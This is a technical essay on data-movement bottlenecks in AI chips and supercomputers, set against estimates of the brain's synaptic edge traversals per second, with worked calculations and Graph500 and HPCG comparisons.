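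On-chip memory also determines whether a matrix multiplication reaches the intensity calculated above. If the matrices are too big to fit, the chip works through them in tiles and loads some numbers more than once. For square tiles of 16-bit numbers, the intensity is about half the tile's width. Tiles 1,000 numbers wide give 500 operations per byte, which is above Rubin's ratio of 208, but tiles 256 wide give only 128, which makes the multiplication memory-bound.

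The main memory of an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. On Rubin, HBM provides 19.2 terabytes per second. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between the 72 GPUs in a rack, is slower. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU, and Tom's Hardware gives 3.6, counting both directions. If NVIDIA's figure also counts both, a GPU can receive 1.5 terabytes per second from the other GPUs in its rack, about a thirteenth of what it can read from its own memory. The network between racks carries 1.6 terabits, or 0.2 terabytes, per second for each GPU, about a hundredth of the memory bandwidth.

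The drop is larger still across a whole machine. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each. Each processor has about 4 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), so together they can read about 180 petabytes per second from HBM. Dongarra puts the machine's bisection bandwidth, the bandwidth between two equal halves at the narrowest cut, at 3.5 petabits per second or more. That is 0.44 petabytes per second, some 400 times less than the total HBM bandwidth.

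Energy per bit also rises with distance. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, uses 40 watts to supply 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At that rate, reading 240 gigabytes of parameters takes about 6 joules for each token. DDR5, ordinary computer memory outside the processor's package, uses about 29 picojoules per bit. Data travels a shorter distance to processors built into the memory chips themselves, which get 5 to 10 times as much bandwidth per watt as standard memory. If "standard" means HBM4, that is 0.3 to 0.6 picojoules per bit.

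Over longer distances, the 10-gigabit Ethernet cable that Cannell's critics cited uses 200 to 500 picojoules per bit at each end. Links in a 2026 data centre are newer and probably more efficient, so the cable is only a rough guide to how steeply energy use rises with distance.

### What GPUs send each other during training

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs. In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the GPUs calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would reduce the model's errors. They then update the parameters before the next step begins. Engineers divide this work among the GPUs in four ways, usually combining several. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, describes what data each method sends between GPUs.

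- **Data parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Before each update the groups have to add their gradients together.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer of the model. The GPUs then have to combine partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives different layers to different GPUs, and each passes its output to the next.
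- **Expert parallelism** applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters in a layer. Different GPUs hold different sets of parameters ("experts"), so tokens have to travel to the right GPU and the results have to be merged.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived how much traffic each method creates. *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers and *w* the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent a token between layers. The four methods divide the work into *D*, *T*, *P* and *E* parts, respectively. The last column applies to the 120-billion-parameter model with 100 layers, a width of 12,288 and batches of 4 million tokens. It uses 4,096 GPUs, with *D* = 64, *T* = 8 and *P* = 8, the same division that Epoch AI reports for a real model, Falcon-180B.

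| Method | Numbers sent per training step | Example (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2N(D − 1) | 15 |
| Tensor (small T) | 4LBw(T − 1) | 138 |
| Pipeline | 2Bw(P − 1) | 0.7 |
| Expert | 2Bw(L − 1)(E − 1)/E | 8.5, if the model had experts and E = 8 |

On Rubin GPUs working at their peak, the arithmetic for one step would take 0.18 seconds. Tensor parallelism would send each GPU 67 gigabytes, which would take 0.045 seconds over NVLink but 0.34 seconds over the slower network between racks. The GPUs would spend much of their time idle if they used the slower network. Epoch AI says engineers therefore use tensor parallelism only over fast links such as NVLink. Data parallelism sends each GPU about 7 gigabytes per step, which the slower network can carry in 0.04 seconds.

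Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but GPUs late in the sequence are idle until the first results reach them. With *P* stages, splitting the batch into *m* pieces reduces the idle share of the time to (*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*), or 18% for 8 stages and 32 pieces. But each GPU then has to read its parameters from memory more often, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. Newer schedules can remove the idle time by rearranging the gradient calculations, though they also need many pieces.

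### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this traffic to estimate the largest training run the hardware could support. They assumed a three-month run on H100s that never fail, in servers of eight. They also assumed that the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and that batches contain about 4 million tokens and grow with the cube root of the number of parameters.

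One analysis found that GPUs remain well used in training runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. In larger runs, each GPU achieves less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. A larger cluster has to cut each matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Halving the width of square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so eventually moving the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

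At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, latency makes a three-month run impossible however many GPUs take part. The calculation is short:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so it needs 20N/B steps.
2. In each step the data passes through L layers forwards and then backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. That makes 4L multiplications, one after another.
3. If each takes at least *t* seconds, the run lasts at least 80NLt/B seconds.

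With t = 9 microseconds, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, three months is enough to train a model of about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 120N² operations, which is about 2 × 10³¹ for a model of this size.

Both thresholds are uncertain because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and nobody knows how large batches can usefully become. The first threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ under a batch-size rule from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and to 3 × 10³⁰ under another published rule. Better hardware also helps, particularly when bandwidth and latency improve together. In the simulations, connecting every H100 at NVLink speed raised the threshold to 4 × 10²⁹, and cutting latency tenfold as well raised it to 5 × 10³¹.

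Rubin racks are a step in that direction, since NVLink now joins 72 GPUs instead of 8. Putting a whole rack into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified bandwidth formula gives a threshold of about 5 × 10³¹. Their equivalent latency formula gives 3 × 10³⁰, so latency would become the tighter limit. This is probably optimistic, because the formula ignores traffic inside the rack.

In 2024, a typical matrix multiplication took 1 to 10 milliseconds, far longer than the latency. The largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the first threshold, about 400 times that number, in about three years. At the growth rate it cites, 4 to 5 times a year, that would take closer to four years.

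### Memory and latency when models answer users

Communication is a more immediate problem when a trained model answers users. Ma and Patterson, both of Google, divide this work into two phases. The model first processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, which is often compute-bound. It then generates its answer one token at a time, which is memory-bound for the reason given above. They expect several trends to increase the demand on memory, including mixture-of-experts models, longer prompts and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Diffusion models, which generate all their tokens at once and then refine them, are the only trend they list that mainly increases the demand for arithmetic.

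Splitting the model across GPUs also adds latency. If eight Rubins each hold an eighth of the 120-billion-parameter model, they can read all its parameters in 1.6 milliseconds instead of 12.5, but they have to combine results in each of the 100 layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the latency of one exchange among eight GPUs at around 10 microseconds, which adds a millisecond per token. Together, the eight GPUs would be only about five times as fast as one. More bandwidth between them would hardly help, since each exchange involves only about 25 kilobytes, which NVLink can carry in well under a tenth of a microsecond. Ma and Patterson conclude that latency matters more than bandwidth for these small, frequent messages.

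### A measured case: HPCG

Supercomputer benchmarks show the effect of data movement on real machines. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their performance on Linpack, which solves a dense system of equations, where every unknown can appear in every equation. Most of Linpack's work is multiplying large matrices. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) instead solves a sparse system, where each equation has only a few unknowns. Such systems are common in physical simulations, in which each point interacts mainly with its neighbours.

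In June 2026, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine led both rankings. It reached 2,198 petaflop/s on Linpack and 22.0 on HPCG, or 1% as much. (A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.)

The roofline model accounts for most of this difference. Much of HPCG's work is multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, which uses each matrix entry only once. Williams and his colleagues give this operation an intensity of 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte. LineShine's processors can perform about 15 64-bit operations for each byte of HBM traffic, so memory bandwidth alone would limit them to 1.1–1.7% of their peak speed. TOP500 (2026) lists the machine's peak as 2,736 petaflop/s, which makes its HPCG result 0.8% of peak. Traffic between nodes and imperfect use of the memory could explain the rest.

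Every machine in the HPCG top ten scores far lower on HPCG than on Linpack, though the gap varies. The American machines El Capitan and Aurora reach 1.0% and 0.6% of their Linpack speeds. Japan's Fugaku reaches 3.6%, which puts it third on HPCG although it is ninth on Linpack. CHIE-4, a Japanese system built from B200s, reaches 2.8%, probably because AI chips have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their 64-bit arithmetic. The TEPS estimates come from Graph500, a benchmark that, unlike HPCG, does not count arithmetic.

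### How AI programs avoid moving data

HPCG is a poor model for most AI work because AI engineers have more freedom to change the calculation, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits. With 4-bit parameters, the 120-billion-parameter model occupies 60 gigabytes, and one Rubin could generate about 320 tokens per second instead of 80. Shorter formats also help compute-bound programs. On a version of Linpack that allows them, LineShine reached 7,920 petaflop/s, 3.6 times its usual score.

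Engineers can also keep data close to where the chip uses it, with large tiles for matrix multiplication or a lot of on-chip memory for whole layers. However, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that off-chip bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when a layer doesn't fit the planned pattern of data reuse. Ma and Patterson recommend stacking processors and memory on top of each other. Putting the processor in the base of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but use a half to a third of the power.

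Batching makes the biggest difference, because a chip serving many users at once can read each parameter once and apply it to a token for every user. With 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic intensity is then roughly equal to the number of tokens in the batch. How To Scale Your Model puts the batch needed to become compute-bound at about 240 tokens on Google's AI chips and 300 on an H100. On Rubin it would be 208. Storing the parameters in 8 bits while still calculating in 16 halves the required batch size, since the chip reads half as many bytes. Training uses batches of millions of tokens, so it can keep the arithmetic units busy.

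Batching has limits even when there are plenty of users. The model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. Different conversations can share the model's parameters but not the cache, so a larger batch means more cache traffic. More generally, an exercise in How To Scale Your Model shows that if every item in a batch needs its own matrix, the intensity stays at about 2 operations per byte (for 8-bit numbers) however large the batch is.

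A machine simulating a single brain in real time couldn't batch in this way, because it would have only one brain's activity to process and each moment would depend on the one before. In this respect it would be more like a language model writing for one user than a model being trained, so the heavy use of arithmetic units in training is weak evidence that such a machine could avoid a communication bottleneck.

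## Counting the brain's edge traversals per second

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links, or edges. Supercomputers earn TEPS scores by searching a very large one, and the score is the number of edges a machine follows each second. AI Impacts treats the brain as a graph with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges, so each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one traversal. The calculation is short:

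TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) × (0.1 to 2)

= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴

The brain therefore makes between 18 trillion and 640 trillion traversals per second, a 36-fold range. The firing rate contributes a factor of 20 and the synapse count a factor of 1.8, so an exact synapse count would still leave a 20-fold range.

### Where the inputs come from

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that the neocortex has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The group found no convincing measurements for the rest of the brain, so it scaled this number up. The multiplier is 1.3 if synapses are proportional to volume, since the neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume, or 2.3 if they are proportional to energy use, since it uses 44% of the brain's energy.

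The calculation of the firing rate also starts with the neocortex, using Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 spikes per second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* assumes that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. The neocortex makes up 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy, so on this assumption neurons in the rest of the brain must fire faster. The average for the whole brain is then 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second. Starting from 1 spike per second in the neocortex, which AI Impacts considers a high estimate, gives 1.8.

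As a check, the group looked at recordings from the visual cortex, where neurons averaged 3 to 4 spikes per second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, and these may be 90% of the total. Dividing the recorded rates by ten to account for them gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second.

The top of the TEPS range seems too high even on these inputs, because it uses the 44% energy share twice. The high synapse count is based on explaining the extra energy outside the neocortex by more synapses, and the high firing rate is based on explaining it by faster firing, so multiplying them counts the same energy twice. Using the energy share once, with 1 spike per second in the neocortex, gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ / 0.44, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which is half the published maximum.

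The low end is less certain because Lennie's rate depends on a small difference between two large numbers. In his budget, the pumps that move ions across membranes use 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute, of which 1.3 × 10²¹ go to maintaining resting voltages and the rest to spikes. Lennie calculates that the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second if the pumps used 40% of the neocortex's energy instead of 50%, and rise to 0.30 if they used 60%. Published estimates of the pumps' share span that whole range.

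The energy budget is more reliable as an upper limit on the firing rate than as an estimate of it. AI Impacts points out that even if nearly all of the energy went to signalling, the rate would be only eight times Lennie's estimate, or about 1.3 spikes per second.

Newer measurements raise the rate slightly. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of how the brain's blood supply meets its energy needs, reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed four times the minimum, and Lennie scaled up their figures. Replacing 4 with 1.25 cuts the energy for pumping ions after a spike by about 30%, which raises the rate from 0.16 to about 0.23.

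### Recomputing with other inputs

Lennie's own synapse count is much higher than AI Impacts'. He uses 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a neocortex of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex alone.

Electron microscopy suggests a number in between. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the human entorhinal cortex and 490 million in area 21, part of the temporal lobe. At these densities, Lennie's volume would contain 1.9 × 10¹⁴ or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million per cubic millimetre, which would give 3.1 × 10¹⁴.

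*Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites a lower figure of about 100 trillion spines in the human cortex. Spines are small knobs on dendrites that receive many of the excitatory synapses. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* notes that some spine counts may be too low by a factor of about three, because they include only spines that stick out sideways in the image.

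Researchers have now recorded firing rates in people. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second as typical of the human cortex, though some studies found 4 to 7. In sleeping people, pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons) averaged about 0.3 spikes per second, and interneurons (which mostly act locally) averaged about 2.

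Rodent firing rates are higher. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, and the standard energy budget for rat cortex assumed 4, according to *Synapses*. These rates probably don't apply to people. Lennie estimates that a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, while human cortex consumes glucose at a third of the rate of rat cortex.

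The table combines these inputs for the neocortex, then divides by 0.44 to cover the whole brain, assuming that traffic elsewhere is proportional to energy use.

| Inputs for the neocortex | Synapses (10¹⁴) | Spikes per second | Neocortex (10¹⁴ TEPS) | Whole brain (10¹⁴ TEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine count, lowest typical human recording | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| AI Impacts' synapse count, Lennie's rate | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
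| Lennie's synapse count and rate | 3.3 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| Area 21 density, pyramidal cells in sleep | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| Cortex model's density, highest typical human recording | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 10 |
| AI Impacts' synapse count, rat rate | 1.4 | 4 | 5.6 | 13 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the energy supply, because Lennie's rate reached only 0.94 even when he adjusted five assumptions to raise it.

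The synapse count and the firing rate are also linked, because a neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike and so can fire less often on the same energy. AI Impacts' count implies about 7,400 synapses per neocortical neuron, while Lennie's figure is 17,500. With the smaller number, Lennie's energy budget would allow about 0.24 spikes per second per neuron instead of 0.16. The neocortex would then make 3.3 × 10¹³ traversals per second instead of 5.3 × 10¹³, so a 2.4-fold difference in synapses changes the result only 1.6-fold. Scaled to the whole brain, these figures are 75 and 120 trillion TEPS, close to the middle of AI Impacts' range on a logarithmic scale.

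### What counts as a traversal

AI Impacts' total could be far too low because it leaves out signals inside neurons. If a simulation divided every neuron into 100 compartments, and each passed its voltage to a neighbour every millisecond, there would be 100,000 messages per neuron per second. If the brain's total is 10¹⁴ synaptic traversals per second, each neuron accounts for only about 1,000 of them. But nearly all of the extra messages would travel very short distances, and a computer could keep them on one processor.

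The calculation also counts one spike crossing one synapse as one edge traversal. If a spike carries more information than a traversal, the estimate is again too low. One of its authors expected this to change the estimate by less than a factor of two.

Duplicate connections, by contrast, can make the count overstate the communication a computer would need. One neuron can have several synapses onto another, as the multi-scale cortex model allows. AI Impacts counts a traversal at each synapse, but a computer could sometimes send a single message and apply it at all of them.

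### Averages over neurons and over synapses

AI Impacts' shortcut, using the average firing rate of neurons for synapses, goes wrong if well-connected neurons fire unusually fast or slowly. In the three-neuron network described earlier it was off by only about a tenth, but the error can be much larger. Take ten neurons:

| Neurons | Fan-out of each | Spikes per second | Traversals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
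| 8 | 5 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The ten neurons have 10,040 synapses in total and fire 0.36 times per second on average. Multiplying these numbers gives about 3,600 traversals per second, but the true total is 10,008, or 2.8 times as many. If the two groups swapped firing rates, the average would be 0.84 and the same multiplication would give about 8,400, which is about four times the true total of 2,040.

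In general, for N neurons,

traversals per second = N × (average fan-out × average rate + covariance of fan-out and rate).

The covariance is positive when neurons with more outgoing synapses fire faster, and AI Impacts' shortcut sets it to zero.

Within the cortex, the error looks small. Interneurons in the human recordings fired almost seven times as often as pyramidal cells. Lennie puts pyramidal cells at 85 to 90% of cortical neurons, and about 90% of the synapses on a pyramidal cell are excitatory. If interneurons are 15% of neurons and supply 10% of synapses, the average rate is 0.56 spikes per second over neurons and 0.47 over synapses, so the shortcut overestimates by less than a fifth.

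Differences between regions could matter more. The neocortex contains 15 to 25% of a mammal's neurons, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, but AI Impacts' scaling gives it 44 to 80% of the synapses. A simple average over neurons would therefore mostly reflect cells outside the neocortex. The 0.29 estimate partly avoids this problem because it weights regions by volume, which probably follows synapse count more closely than neuron count does.

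### Spikes that fail to cross

A spike can reach a synapse without releasing any transmitter, in which case the receiving neuron gets no signal. AI Impacts' formula counts these failures as traversals, so it overstates the number of signals that get through. If half of the spikes that reach a synapse fail this way, as Lennie assumes, the formula overstates the number by a factor of two.

The true failure rate is uncertain. Lennie cites experiments near body temperature in which fewer than 20% of transmissions failed when spikes were infrequent, and he describes his 50% figure as conservative. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes large release sites and large stores of transmitter in human synapses, which are consistent with high reliability. But *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* calls the release probability of cortical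 synapses surprisingly low and explains it as a way to save energy.

An error in the assumed failure rate partly cancels out in an energy-based estimate. When synapses are more reliable, each spike uses more energy, so the neocortex can sustain fewer spikes. Lennie's firing rate falls to 0.12 spikes per second if 20% of transmissions fail and rises to 0.24 if 80% fail. Each synapse then transmits successfully 0.10 or 0.05 times per second, respectively, compared with 0.08 in his main estimate.

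### A lower bound for one kind of simulation

AI Impacts' figure is a lower bound for simulations that include neural connections and firing, because such a simulation has to follow the edge from each spiking neuron to every neuron the spike reaches in order to compute its effect there.

The bound applies to a simulation that runs in real time. A simulation that took ten seconds to simulate each second would need a tenth of the TEPS. The bound also depends on the firing rate of the simulated network. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports tests of a platform for simulating the human brain, using networks whose neurons averaged 7.6 spikes per second. At that rate, a network with AI Impacts' number of synapses would need 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ TEPS.

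The bound is also not strict, because a program could decide at the sending neuron which transmissions will fail and skip them, or combine duplicate connections. A cautious minimum would be 18 trillion TEPS, the bottom of the range, or half that if half of all transmissions fail.

These estimates don't set a minimum for a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities, as in Carlsmith's analogy of the brick bridge. At 10¹⁴ traversals per second, the brain of a person who spends two minutes multiplying two six-digit numbers makes about 10¹⁶ traversals. A processor can do the multiplication in one operation. Most of the person's traversals serve other purposes, such as seeing and breathing, but the example still shows that a brain can make far more traversals during a task than the task requires.

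Computer designers also face different energy constraints. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can use about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Designers therefore have a strong reason to replace communication with local computation wherever they can.

AI Impacts bases a claim about machines with human abilities on the TEPS figure, but it has to add the condition that communication is a major bottleneck both for brains and for the hardware that replicates their functions.

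## Comparing the brain's figure with supercomputers

Graph500 ranks supercomputers by traversed edges per second (TEPS) twice a year. In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs took first place with 410 trillion TEPS, within the range of 18 to 640 trillion that AI Impacts estimates for the brain. But the two figures measure different things, since the brain's traversals are spikes arriving at synapses, while a computer's score includes many edges that a good search program skips.

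### How Graph500 measures TEPS

Every run begins with a random list of edges, from which the machine builds a graph. The benchmark then picks 64 starting nodes at random, excluding any without links. From each of these the machine runs a breadth-first search, which finds the starting node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it can reach no new nodes. For every node it finds, the program records a "parent", the node from which the search reached it. The score is the number of edges in the searched part of the graph divided by the search time.

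The parents form a tree, which the benchmark checks for errors. SPEC's *854.graph500 s*, the documentation for a related benchmark, lists the rules. For example, the tree must have a single root and visit each node only once, and two nodes that share an edge can differ by at most one step in their distance from the root. The rules do not require the program to have looked at every edge.

Entrants choose the size of their graph, which Graph500 expresses as a "scale". A graph of scale 41 has 2⁴¹ nodes, or 2.2 trillion, and 16 times as many edges.

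The score leaves out the time needed to build the graph. In the June 2025 Graph500 list, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took 6,788 seconds, almost two hours, to build a graph that it then searched in 0.7 seconds. A brain also has most of its wiring in place before using it, but it keeps changing its synapses as it learns, and the benchmark includes nothing equivalent.

### A search on six nodes

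An example graph has six nodes, A to F, and nine edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. A search from A finds B and C in its first step. It then finds D and E from B and C, and F from D. Finally, it checks F's links and finds nothing new.

At each step, this ordinary search checks every edge of the nodes it has just reached, including edges back to nodes it had already reached. It therefore checks each of the 9 edges twice, once from each end, for a total of 18 checks. If the search takes 3 microseconds, the score is 9 edges divided by 3 microseconds, or 3 million TEPS.

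Direction-optimising search saves checks by working from the unreached nodes once it has reached enough of the others. For each unreached node, the program goes through the node's links, looking for any node reached in the previous step, and stops as soon as it finds one. Suppose the program switches to this method after the first step. For D, it checks B, which the first step reached, and stops. It does the same for E with C. For F, it checks D and E, but the search had not reached either of them before this step, so it has to check F again in the next one.

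| Step | Search starts from | Checks, ordinary search | Checks, direction-optimising search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B, C | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | D, E | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | F | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 7 |

The program never checks B–C, C–D or D–E, but all nine edges still count toward the score. If the time falls in proportion to the number of checks, the score rises from 3 million to 7.7 million TEPS.

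The savings are larger in a large graph. A Graph500 graph has 16 edges per node, so the average node has 32 links, since each edge has two ends. If half of a node's links lead to nodes that the search has just reached, the node needs only two checks on average to find a parent. The program must check at least one edge for each node it finds, so the minimum is about a sixteenth of the edges. The minimum is lower if many nodes have no links, because the search never has to find them.

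Some entries in the June 2025 list name their software. Germany's SuperMUC-NG, for example, used a program with "diropt" in its name. Many others, including those for Fugaku and the H100 cluster, list only "custom".

A node in a search needs only one parent, so the program can stop at the first one it finds. A simulated brain could not use this shortcut, because a neuron responds to the combined effect of all the spikes that reach it.

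### The record since 2014

| List | Machine | Trillion TEPS | Scale | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia (US) | 24 | 41 | – |
| June 2025 | Fugaku (Japan) | 204 | 43 | 152,064 |
| June 2025 | eos-dfw (US) | 127 | 40 | 512 |
| November 2025 | eos-dfw (US) | 410 | 41 | 1,024 |

Sequoia scored 23,751 billion TEPS in 2014, just inside the brain's range. Eleven years later, the H100 cluster eos-dfw searched a graph of the same size 17 times as fast.

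Fugaku held first place for years. It scored 204 trillion traversed edges per second in November 2024, and Fujitsu's *富士通など、世界初 スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」を用いてグラフ解析性能200 TeraTEPSを突破* (2024) announced that it was the first machine to pass 200 trillion. RIKEN (2025), one of the organisations behind the entry, reported about the same score in June 2025, when Fugaku came first for the eleventh time in a row.

Better software probably accounts for part of eos-dfw's rise. Between June and November 2025 its number of servers doubled, but its score more than tripled, on a graph twice as large. NVIDIA, which made the winning entry, credits a new system of "active messages". Instead of fetching data from another server, a GPU sends that server a small message that causes the data to be processed where it is. Programs had already used this method on ordinary processors, but hundreds of thousands of threads can send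 messages at a time on a GPU, compared with a few hundred on those processors. The system also groups the messages to make better use of the network.

In the next list, from June 2026, eos-dfw was still first, LineShine entered in second place and Fugaku was third, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of the rankings by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. LineShine's score must therefore be between 204 and 410 trillion, unless eos-dfw or Fugaku improved its score.

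The record also understates how much hardware exists. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI of the two largest AI data centres it tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. Together they have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, about 260 times the number in the record run, and neither appears in the June 2026 top ten. A machine that size would not score 260 times as high, because traffic between distant servers would slow it down. But if the score grew roughly in line with the number of GPUs, a small part of either site could reach the top of the brain's range, which is only 1.6 times the record.

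### How many edges the H100s followed

The cluster's network bandwidth puts a rough limit on how many of the 410 trillion edges could have involved a separate message. Each H100 accounts for 50 billion TEPS and, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, has about 50 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, or one byte per edge. But a message has to identify its destination node, and picking one of 2.2 trillion nodes takes 41 bits, or just over five bytes. The whole cluster could therefore send about 80 trillion such messages per second, a fifth of its TEPS score.

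In a random graph divided among 1,024 servers, almost every edge joins nodes on different servers. The program must therefore have skipped most of the edges or described them in far fewer bits. For example, it could send one bit for each node, in a fixed order, to show whether the search has just reached it.

AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that, if communication is the bottleneck, existing hardware could probably match a brain, or at least reach a thirtieth of its level. That thirtieth is measured against the top of the brain's estimated range. The score of 410 trillion is about two-thirds of the same figure, and 80 trillion messages is an eighth. If the program looked at only a sixteenth of the edges, it followed 26 trillion per second, about a twenty-fifth of the top of the range.

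The middle figure seems the best guide to the cluster's capacity for handling spikes if each spike needed a separate message to every synapse. It is close to the 75 to 120 trillion traversals that Lennie's energy budget implies for the brain. A simulation would need fewer messages if it sent each spike only once to each server.

### How the benchmark's graph differs from the brain

| | H100 run | Fugaku | Brain |
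|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2.2 trillion | 8.8 trillion | 86 billion |
| Edges | 35 trillion | 141 trillion | 180–320 trillion |
| Edges per node | 16 | 16 | 2,100–3,700 |
| Uses of each edge per second | 12 | 1.4 | 0.1–2 |

AI Impacts argues that the difference in edges per node matters little, because a group of adjacent nodes in the machine can be treated as a single node with all the group's outside edges. If each edge is counted at both ends, a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 edges and a benchmark node has 32. A chain of 120 to 210 benchmark nodes would therefore have as many outside edges as one neuron. On this view, the graph in the H100 run resembles a brain with 10 to 18 billion neurons.

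The number of edges is harder to dismiss, because the edges have to fit in memory. Listing 180 trillion synapses, with 37 bits to identify the receiving neuron at each, would take about 830 terabytes, and listing 320 trillion would take 1,480. The 8,192 GPUs have 655 terabytes of their own memory. The servers each have another 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, which would be enough, but the GPUs can't read it nearly as fast. Compression would reduce the memory needed, while storing the strength of each synapse would increase it. The number of edges has less effect on search time per edge. AI Impacts expects the difficulty of a search to grow with edges × log(edges), because it takes more bits to specify an edge in a larger graph. Going from 35 trillion edges to 320 trillion would then make each traversal only about 7% harder.

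The H100 run reached its score by searching a smaller graph more often. It could search all 35 trillion edges in 0.09 seconds, so it used each one about 12 times per second. The brain has five to nine times as many edges and uses each less often. Fugaku's run is closer to the brain in both respects, although its score is half as high.

The brain's connections are more local than those of a random graph, which AI Impacts points out should be a particularly hard case because a node's neighbours could be anywhere in the machine. If a neuron has 2,000 outgoing synapses and a computer scatters the receiving neurons at random over 1,024 servers, each spike has to go to about 880 servers. If 90% of the synapses instead connect to neurons on the same server as the sender, the other 200 reach only about 180 servers, and the number of messages falls by almost 80%. A simulation that placed neighbouring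 neurons together could therefore need much less network traffic than its TEPS suggest.

A real-time brain simulation would face tighter timing constraints than a graph search. A search reaches each node once and then stops, so a program can collect a large batch of messages before sending them. If the H100 search took eight steps, each would have lasted 11 milliseconds on average. A real-time simulation that advanced one millisecond at a time and exchanged spikes after every step would need eleven times as many rounds of messages per second, and latency would take up a larger share of each round. The same neurons would also fire repeatedly, and the simulation would have to update them even in steps when no spike arrived.

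It is hard to say which of these differences matters most without running a brain simulation. AI Impacts expects the distribution of connections to make only a small difference, which may be true of an ordinary search, since it looks at every edge. The claim is less convincing when the score includes skipped edges, because the number a program can skip depends on the pattern of connections.

### High scores on small graphs

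The size of the graph affects the score much more than that small logarithmic adjustment suggests. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks machines by TEPS per watt, with separate lists for graphs below scale 30 and for larger ones. Tianhe-HNU, a single server at China's Hunan University and the National Supercomputing Center in Changsha, leads the list for smaller graphs. It has 64 processor cores and scored 1,845 billion TEPS using 83 watts. By comparison, each server in the H100 run had eight GPUs and contributed 400 billion TEPS.

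Tianhe-HNU searched a graph of scale 26, with 67 million nodes and 1.1 billion edges. The H100 graph had 33,000 times as many edges. If each edge were a synapse, 1.1 billion edges would be enough for only 300,000 to 500,000 neurons at the brain's number of synapses per neuron. The graph takes up a few gigabytes, so it fits easily in one server and the search needs no network.

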